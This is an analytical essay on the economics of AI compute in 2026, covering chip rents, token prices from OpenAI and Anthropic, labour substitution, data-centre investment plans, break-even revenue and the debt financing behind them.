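Epoch then allowed for a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. It also adjusted the formula to fit 111 real test runs, which implied that chips reach about 65% of their rated calculation speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Below are the final estimates for all 3.4 million chips.

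| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Epoch estimates that this capacity grows 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size, as companies install more and better chips. Demand seems to be growing faster. Google's token count rose about tenfold in a year, and the newsletter Exponential View estimates that the total for all providers rose by about as much.

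Epoch's warning of a "compute crunch" depends more on these growth rates than on any shortage in May. Exponential View's estimate comes to about 5 billion tokens a second, but it appears to count input as well as output. With eight input tokens for every output token, about 560 million would be output, which is less than 3% of what the chips could produce at that length. If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, demand would catch up in a little over three years, or sooner if requests got longer or most customers wanted models larger than Kimi K2.6. Training and research also use many of the chips, although the estimate leaves out the other 60% of the world's computing power.

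Epoch's other measure of demand is hypothetical. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If every programmer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as these employees, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Epoch calculated the top of that range for requests with 25,000 input tokens. At that length, the chips could produce 6 billion tokens a second, enough to meet that demand. At 128,000 input tokens, they could produce only about 500 million.

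Epoch calls its comparison highly uncertain. It doesn't know how large the models generating today's tokens are, so small models could account for much of the tenfold growth. Several sellers also changed their prices during the period, which affects demand.

The biggest omission is better methods, which let a smaller model do the same work. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these cut the cost of a given result to about a third each year. Together with 3.4-fold growth in capacity, this would increase the supply of AI at a fixed level of ability about tenfold a year, as fast as token use has been growing.

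Epoch expects the price of frontier models to rise for those willing to pay, while everyday users move to smaller models that soon match today's frontier. If Epoch is right, a shortage would make the largest models expensive without making AI worse for most people.

### Rising rents and falling token prices

Chip rents since May suggest that capacity is tight. The spot rent for Nvidia's B200 chip, which customers pay without a long contract, rose 28% between May and November, according to Silicon Data figures in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Rents rose 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month contracts. Rents for older chips such as the H100 rose less. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% in October, according to Scott (2026), *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

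Nvidia described larger increases on its November earnings call. Some customers renewed multi-year contracts for its older Hopper chips at twice the original price, and the rent for its B300 had risen more than 60% since launch, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), an automatically written summary of the call. Nvidia has an interest in presenting its chips as scarce, but the Silicon Data figures also show increases.

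The level of rents is harder to measure than the trend. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Comparing transactions in one month with advertisements in a later month could therefore show a 29% increase even if no rent had changed.

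Nvidia's chips deliver more performance per dollar each year, but this doesn't lower the price of renting them during a shortage. That price depends on what the keenest customers will pay, and the chip's owner keeps whatever exceeds the cost. Rental prices fall towards cost only when enough new chips arrive.

Tokens can still get cheaper, because their cost also depends on how many of them a chip produces.

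**Compute cost per token = rent per chip-hour ÷ tokens per chip-hour**

If a chip rents for $3 an hour and produces 2 million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost $1.50. If the rent then rises 28% to $3.84 but better software doubles the chip's output, the cost falls to $0.96 per million.

This is why rising rents and falling token prices don't prove that the industry's losses are growing, as Phillips suggests. In the first half of 2026, the compute that served Anthropic's customers cost less than a fifth of its revenue. Its third-quarter loss also reflects its spending on developing new models.

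Higher chip rents hurt sellers with thin margins most. If chips account for 20% of the price of a token, a 28% rent increase takes another 5.6% of the seller's revenue. If they account for 80%, it takes another 22%, and the seller makes a loss. Epoch guesses that OpenAI charges about twice what it costs to serve its GPT models, while Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. Higher rents therefore put the most pressure on companies that host open-weight models, and these companies sell some of the cheapest tokens on the market.

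Long leases delay the effect of higher chip rents. A developer that signed a two-year lease in 2025 keeps paying the old rent until the lease ends, and the cloud company that owns the chips misses out on the increase. Developers start paying the higher rent when they renew. Customers have paid little of the extra cost so far.

### Memory, power and borrowing

AI data centres also compete with other buyers for memory. The flash storage maker Sandisk says data centres now account for half of the market for NAND, the flash memory used in storage drives. It expects their share to reach 60% within one to two years, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. This growing share suggests pressure on supply but doesn't measure how much more AI companies are paying. The speed of the memory built into AI chips matters more for producing tokens than flash storage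 does. Epoch estimates that the chips' total memory speed grows 4.1-fold a year, faster than their computing power.

Electricity affects AI prices more through delays than through the power bill. If an H100 and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts, and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the chip uses 11 cents' worth of electricity an hour. That is about 4% of a $2.74 hourly rent, so doubling the price of power would add only another 4%, whereas chips waiting for a grid connection can't produce any tokens.

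Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, estimates that building a new data centre takes 18 to 36 months, expanding chip production takes about 24 months, and power infrastructure takes years. But a popular new application can multiply requests tenfold within days. Political resistance could slow construction further. Phillips notes that opposition to data centres was an issue in the November 2026 American elections.

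Phillips also expects rising borrowing costs to make AI more expensive to provide. Suppose a chip and the equipment around it cost $40,000, the owner borrows the full amount for five years, and customers rent the chip 80% of the time. The repayments come to $1.36 per rented hour at 6% interest and $1.47 at 9%. Doubling the price of electricity would add about the same 11 cents to the hourly cost.

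A larger risk is that lenders refuse to lend. Five of the largest builders were already on course to spend more on capital projects than their operations brought in, so without loans they would have to build less. Existing chips would stay scarce for longer, and their owners could keep charging high rents.

Cloud companies don't expect the shortage to end soon. Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying in July that the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027. Jassy had a motive to say this because he was defending plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, but the rise in rents supports his claim.

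### What sellers choose to charge

Sellers can raise prices even if their costs don't change. Xing argues that low prices are temporary because sellers, to win customers, currently charge far less than tokens cost to produce. The evidence on tokens priced by the million doesn't support this. Evans cites widely reported gross margins on inference of 40–50% after server costs but before the cost of training new models.

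Many developers charge too little to cover the cost of training on top of inference. Evans writes that training costs far more than the revenue from inference, but this no longer seems true of Anthropic, whose total compute spending was a little over half of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

Once a company has paid for a training run, the cost of that run doesn't change the most profitable price for its tokens today. But training costs can still raise prices later. If developers can't recover the cost of one model, some will stop paying for the next, and those that remain will face less competition.

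Will Sommer, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thinks AI companies must earn nearly $2 trillion a year by 2029 to justify their spending on data centres (Tangermann, 2026, *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*). Gartner calculates that with a 10% profit margin on each token, token use would have to grow 50,000- to 100,000-fold by 2030. That means growing 15- to 18-fold a year for four years, compared with about tenfold a year recently. A higher margin would reduce the growth they need, so companies have a strong reason to raise prices if competition allows.

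Some subscriptions appear to cost more to serve than they bring in. The programmer Simon Willison used $110.42 worth of tokens in one day of testing Claude Fable 5 on a $100-a-month plan (quoted in Park, 2026, *Fable 5 Goes Paid*). If the compute cost Anthropic a fifth of the list price, five such days would cost more than the monthly fee.

Anthropic has moved some of its heaviest users to metered billing. Tangermann reports that in April 2026 it stopped subscribers from using their plans to run OpenClaw, a third-party agent tool, and told them to pay by the token. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough capacity. Anthropic says Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, is available to subscribers again.

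Switching from a flat fee to usage-based pricing can multiply a heavy user's bill even if list prices don't change. Someone who asks a few questions a day may well pay less.

Developers have also raised their top prices by launching more expensive models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, cost roughly twice as much as GPT-5.4, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026). Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI charged the same prices for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, according to CloudZero. Customers who were happy with an older model didn't have to pay the new price.

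OpenAI also charges more for urgent work. Its price list as of November 2026, *Flagship models*, gives these prices for a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Service | Price |
|---|---|
| Batch processing, for work that can wait | $20 |
| Background work, finished within 8 hours | $24 |
| Background work, finished within 2 hours | $28 |
| Standard | $40 |
| Fast | $80 |
| Ultrafast, until the end of February 2027 | $120 |
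| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $240 |

Xing compares tokens to electricity because sellers can't store either. A chip that sits idle at night can't produce tokens for the morning rush. Electricity prices can briefly rise to more than 100 times their normal level, and Xing thinks token prices are likely to have similar peaks after about 2027.

The comparison with electricity leaves out some of the choices that AI customers have. A company can send easy requests to a smaller model, while a hospital has no cheaper kind of electricity for its lights. The company can also leave a job to run overnight and save 40% or more. The more buyers use these options, the less prices have to rise when capacity is short.

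### What keeps prices down

OpenAI's cheaper models show that prices can fall quickly even while rents are rising. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced three models: the flagship Sol, the mid-tier Terra and the cheapest, Luna. They went on general sale on 9 July, according to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra.

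OpenAI also cut developer prices for GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 20% in August (Business Standard, *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%*, 2026). In September, it released new versions of Sol and Luna at no more than half the price of the old ones (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). On 17 November, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra at a lower price than the first Astra (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026). Prices below are per million input and output tokens.

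| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's best model | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Sol | $5 and $30 | $1 and $6 |
| 30 July | Sol | $5 and $30 | $0.20 and $1.20 |
| Late August | Sol | $4 and $20 | $0.20 and $1.20 |
| 22 September | Astra, $10 and $50 | $2 and $10 | $0.10 and $0.50 |
| 17 November | Astra, $8 and $40 | $2 and $10 | $0.10 and $0.50 |

Within three months, Luna's price fell tenfold for input and 12-fold for output, and the September version scored higher on benchmarks. But a customer who always used OpenAI's best model paid twice as much per input token in September as in June.

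OpenAI attributed the July price cuts to greater efficiency. According to an OpenAI post quoted by Willison (2026), the company used GPT-5.6 Sol to improve the software that runs its models. Sol found work that the chips could do in advance, do in parallel or skip, which cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Other experiments by Sol made token generation over 15% more efficient. If the two gains are separate, the total saving is about 30%.

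That is well short of Luna's 80% price cut. Luna may have benefited from other improvements, but OpenAI probably also accepted a lower margin, and Chinese competition was an obvious reason to do so. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that cheap Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder made the same point in its headline, *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*.

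Open-weight models limit what any company can charge for abilities these models have matched. In May, Epoch rated Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 at about the level GPT-5 had reached the previous August. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for it, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI could charge the extra $26 only for what GPT-5.5 did better, or for its brand and service.

Governments could weaken this competition. Evans notes that China is reportedly considering regulating open models and that people close to President Trump have suggested doing so in America. Restrictions in either country would give closed developers more room to raise prices, though hosts could probably keep running models whose files are already public.

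Developers also undercut their own best models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was on sale by early August, less than two months after Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that it was cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. In August, Tunguz calculated that two mid-priced models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, had 96% of the intelligence of the two leading Claude models at about 40% of the cost.

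Anthropic responded by cutting prices too. In September it left Fable's list price at $10 and $50 but cut 75% from the charge for text the model had already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In November it cut the list price to $8 and $40. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the two companies' top prices also matched in September. Both companies have been cutting prices, although identical prices can be a sign that sellers want to avoid a price war.

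Evans thinks such competition will turn AI models into a low-margin commodity once the shortage eases. He compares them to mobile data, among other things. Mobile traffic has grown by several orders of magnitude over 20 years and the industry takes in $1 trillion a year, but mobile networks' share prices have stayed flat. Companies that built products on top of the networks captured most of the value.

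In chipmaking, by contrast, the cost of a leading factory doubles every four years, and the number of companies that can build one has fallen from dozens to one, Taiwan's TSMC, which earns good margins. If training the next frontier model became too expensive for all but one or two AI developers, they could earn good margins too. There is little sign of that yet. Evans points out that Mark Zuckerberg's and Elon Musk's companies both returned to the top of the rankings within six months.

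### Three prices with different prospects

The price of today's level of AI ability will almost certainly keep falling. B200 rents rose 28% over six months, which is about 64% a year. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, the cost of that result still falls by about 45% a year (1.64 ÷ 3 = 0.55). Rents would have to triple every year to cancel out the improvement. Much slower research is a more serious threat to falling prices, because if methods improved only 1.5-fold a year while rents kept rising this fast, the cost would rise.

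The price of the newest capabilities is much harder to predict. The output price of OpenAI's newest main model rose fivefold between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, then fell by a fifth with GPT-6.2 Astra. Frontier models got more expensive over the summer, as Epoch had predicted, but prices fell in November. The next price depends on how far ahead the next model is and how much capacity its developer can spare. Prices well above today's are possible. Fable 5 launched at less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview, so Anthropic must have charged more than $100 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, which it sold only to selected customers.

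The price of compute rose in 2026, but contract prices suggest that renters don't expect B200 rents to keep climbing. If 12-month and 24-month contracts cost the same per hour in May and then rose by 22% and 14%, the implied rent for the second year rose only about 6%. Renters may expect new data centres to relieve the shortage by then, or newer chips to make the B200 less attractive. Jassy's forecast for 2027 implies that the shortage will last longer.

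## How far could spending on AI compute grow?

As AI gets cheaper, its share of business spending will grow only if companies can replace other things they pay for with it, above all labor. If AI mostly helps people do their existing jobs, companies will eventually have as much of it as they can use, and further price falls will reduce what they spend on it.

### Substitutes and complements

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily buyers switch between two inputs. When AI's price falls by 1% relative to wages, buyers use about σ% more AI relative to labour. If σ is constant:

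**AI spending ÷ labour spending = k × (price of AI ÷ wage)^(1−σ)**

Here k reflects how useful each input is. Suppose a company spends 10% of its budget on AI and 90% on staff, and the price of AI falls tenfold while wages stay the same.

| σ | AI's share of the budget afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 53% |

Even in the first row, the company uses about three times as much AI relative to labour as before, but it pays much less for it.

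An insurer that lets AI agents settle claims instead of hiring more clerks is substituting AI for labour. A hospital that uses AI to write up consultations is using it as a complement, because each consultation still needs a doctor and a patient, and cheaper notes don't increase the number of either.

The elasticity can change as a technology matures. Epoch AI interprets the history of computing as showing that σ was above one until about 2000 and below one afterwards, when the market became saturated. When an input makes up a small part of costs, as AI does at most companies, σ is close to the price elasticity of demand. Spending stayed flat when token prices fell in late summer 2026, which on its own would imply a σ of about one. But by then more companies were paying for AI and better models had come out. Both changes should have raised spending, so σ is probably somewhat below one in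 the short run. It should be higher over several years, since companies need time to reorganise work around AI.

Better models could also raise spending on AI compute. If a model drafts only half of a report, an employee still has to finish it, but a model that reliably writes the whole report can do the job alone.

### The case for a hundredfold increase

In its high-end scenario, Epoch argues that if AI could do everything that people do, businesses would have a reason to spend as much on compute as they now spend on wages. American wages are about 60% of GDP, and spending on computing hardware was about 0.6% in early 2025, so this would be a hundredfold increase.

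Some of that increase has already happened. Epoch later estimated that the share had reached about 1.5% in early 2026, though this estimate also counts buildings and networking. That leaves room for a further 40-fold rise.

The argument assumes that AI can do physical work as well as office work, in which case some of the money would be spent on robots rather than compute. It also assumes that customers and governments would accept machines in every job, including those where people may prefer a human. Most importantly, it assumes that AI sellers could charge as much as employers now pay in wages. That is the most employers would pay to have today's work done, and competition between sellers would push the price well below it. Competition from AI would probably lower wages too, which would further limit what sellers could charge.

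The table shows how much this matters, assuming that the total amount of work stays the same and all spending on AI goes to compute.

| Share of paid work done by AI | Price of AI work | Spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All | Same as wages | 60% |
| All | A tenth of wages | 6% |
| A quarter | Half of wages | 7.5% |
| A quarter | A tenth of wages | 1.5% |

In the last row, AI does a quarter of all paid work in America for about what the country already spends on computing infrastructure. For spending to reach 60% of GDP if AI work costs a tenth of the human wage, employers would have to buy ten times the amount of work that people do now.

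Only part of the money spent on AI would reach the companies that build data centres. Anthropic spent about 55% of its revenue on compute in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, AI sales equal to 60% of GDP would pay for compute worth 33% of GDP.

A much larger economy could make up for all of this. Epoch mentions analyses in which AI that replaces all labour makes GDP grow by more than 30% a year. After ten years of 30% growth, the economy would be nearly 14 times its current size, and 6% of it would be worth more than four fifths of today's GDP. So the labour share doesn't cap spending in dollars. The hundredfold figure is better read as the result of one set of favourable assumptions than as a forecast.

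Without that kind of growth, spending can't keep rising at its recent pace for long. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that investment in AI chips and data centres was close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. It also found that the largest cloud companies were increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. If investment grew at that rate and world output stayed the same, investment would reach 60% of world output in less than eight years.

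The leading developers can keep growing faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the total. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the world's AI investment would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would pass $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch thinks would be feasible only if AI had dramatically sped up economic growth.

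Compute could grow even if spending levelled off, because companies would keep adding new chips to those they already had, and each new generation would do more for the same money.

### Why demand could level off or arrive late

Epoch also describes how demand for AI could saturate, as demand for computers did. Once nearly everyone had a good model for routine tasks, extra compute would add little, and a method that halved the compute needed for an answer would roughly halve the hardware that companies need.

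Few companies are near that point. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in the year to September 2026, and just over 1,900 brought it at least $1 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Many more companies could afford to spend that much, but so far they don't have enough work that they want AI to do at that price.

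Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason why that work may be slow to appear. They expect models to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of AI's effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would arrive 30% sooner, and improving the discovery model further would not make it arrive any earlier. The drug company would have little reason to pay for a better model until regulators found a faster way to run trials, the kind of reform Kapoor and his co-authors want.

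They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. If that gap persists, heavy spending may stay concentrated in programming and other work that is easy to check.

The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) is mainly about timing, since it puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, on which people eventually spent enormous sums. But a delay would hurt anyone who had already bought the chips. If a server lasts six years and has no paying customers for the first two, its owner loses a third of its working life.

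AI companies' revenue shows no sign of such a delay yet. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Hardly any technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue double it in a year. But much of this revenue came from programming, where results are easy to check and buyers are used to new software, so it is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals or law firms will adopt AI.

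### A bet on later demand

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the 2026 investment plans of the four American cloud companies that spend the most. The plans add up to somewhat less than the $800 billion in the Goldman Sachs forecast that Phillips reported.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
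| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Goldman may count more companies or more kinds of spending. A FactSet estimate, also near $800 billion, included finance leases and customers' prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). Not all of the money is for AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for about 65% of the company's capital spending in the third quarter.

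The four companies together invested over $210 billion that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its plan for the year by $5 billion in October, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late. The companies have signalled larger budgets for 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. Even so, Goldman's forecast of $1.1 trillion for 2027 implies growth of about 38%, roughly half the recent pace.

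None of this proves that the demand exists. The companies are buying for customers they expect to have in 2028 or 2030, and telecom companies invested just as confidently before their market collapsed in 2001–2002. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, but it was defending its budget and had a reason to be optimistic.

Some of the spending does meet a need that already exists. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, which turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A company wouldn't normally accept that unless it was short of capacity, although Anthropic may have wanted some of it for research. (Its net loss for the first nine months of the year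 was far larger, at $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge related to financing agreements, as Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) explains.)

Anthropic's long-term contracts are much riskier. By November it had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) points out that some contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity, while its customers can leave at any time.

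The compute contracts Anthropic has already signed average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Its annualised revenue at the end of October 2026 was about $81 billion. To pay for those contracts and keep compute at 55% of revenue, it would need annual revenue of more than $210 billion.

Meta's plans show that a company can expect to profit from using less compute. Meta told investors that its AI model Muse is expensive to run, but that it expects to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Muse would then become profitable once it brought in enough revenue. If use of Muse grew less than tenfold in that time, Meta would need less compute to run it than it does now.

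### How much revenue would cover the investment?

If we assume that all of Goldman's $800 billion for 2026 is spent on AI, the revenue needed to pay for it depends on four further assumptions.

- Servers and networking equipment take 65% of the money and last six years, while buildings take 35% and last 20. The split and the six years are Google's figures. Google gives its data centres lives of seven to 40 years.
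- Investors require a return of 8% a year.
- Running costs are 5% of the original investment each year, or $40 billion. Electricity would be about half of that if equipment costing $40,000 draws 1.4 kilowatts and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rest, for staff and repairs, is a guess.
- Compute takes half of what customers pay for AI, close to Anthropic's recent ratio. The other half covers developers' staff, sales and any profit.

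Recovering $520 billion over six years and $280 billion over 20, at 8%, takes about $140 billion a year. Running costs bring the total to $180 billion, and customers would have to pay twice that. The table repeats the calculation, in billions of dollars a year, for other chip lifetimes.

| Life of servers | Recovering the investment | Running costs | Revenue needed from compute | Revenue needed from AI customers |
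|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 230 | 40 | 270 | 540 |
| 4 years | 185 | 40 | 225 | 450 |
| 6 years | 140 | 40 | 180 | 360 |
| 8 years | 120 | 40 | 160 | 320 |

Parekh (2026), *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, reports annualised revenue of $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI, a total of roughly $150 billion. That is about 40% of the $360 billion needed in the six-year case. Annualised revenue scales recent weeks' sales up to a year, so these figures are higher than what the companies have earned. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, for example, is $68 billion.

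The comparison overstates the gap because other companies also sell AI. Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose which posts and adverts to show, and nobody records the money this brings in as AI revenue. If only three quarters of the $800 billion is for AI, the revenue needed falls to $270 billion.

However, $360 billion covers only one year's investment. On the same assumptions, Goldman's $1.1 trillion for 2027 would need another $495 billion a year in revenue, for a total of $855 billion, excluding anything built before 2026. If the two developers had to earn all of that themselves and their revenue kept tripling every year, they would reach $855 billion in about 19 months. If their revenue grew 50% a year, it would take more than four years, and the servers bought in 2026 would by then be near the end of their lives.

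Whether six years is a realistic lifetime for a chip depends on whether chips stay scarce. Vontobel's *Open vs. closed models*, written for the investment firm's clients, notes that Nvidia chips from 2020 still earn money in data centres and that lifetimes may be longer than companies assume while supply is tight. New capacity would shorten them, because customers have little reason to rent an old chip when better ones are available.

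The table also assumes that a server earns the same amount every year. If rents fell by 20% a year, servers that last six years would have to earn about 55% more in their first year to make up for lower rents later. Customers would then need to pay about $485 billion in that year instead of $360 billion.

### Who carries the debt

The four companies used to pay for their data centres easily out of profits. By Fitzgerald's count, their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell 70% in the year to September 2026, to $62 billion. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Microsoft is in a stronger position, with better cash flow than analysts expected, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026).

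Borrowing fills much of the gap. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments (promises to pay that don't appear among a company's debts) at more than $4 trillion. Meta, for instance, is funding 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas. Other investors are supplying the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029.

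The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that it makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when, for example, a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends the money on renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company can report $10 billion of revenue even though no outside customer has paid for anything. If investors take that revenue as a sign of demand and lend more against it, a disappointing year at the developer also hurts the cloud company and its lenders.

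The Bank thinks the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. Those expectations have been unstable. In one week in November, companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices partly recovered. But the Bank found that the effects on other markets had been limited and the UK's financial system had held up well.

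The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half financed from outside the companies building it, mostly through debt. If Goldman Sachs's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are right, the largest American cloud companies alone would invest a total of more than $5 trillion by the end of 2030, even if their annual investment stopped growing after 2027.

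The Bank also suspects that borrowing on this scale is helping to raise interest rates around the world. In the break-even calculation, raising the required return from 8% to 10% adds about $11 billion a year to the cost of the $800 billion investment, while cutting the servers' life from six years to four adds about $45 billion. If lenders stopped lending altogether, most of the big builders would have to cut their investment immediately, even if their customers still wanted more compute.
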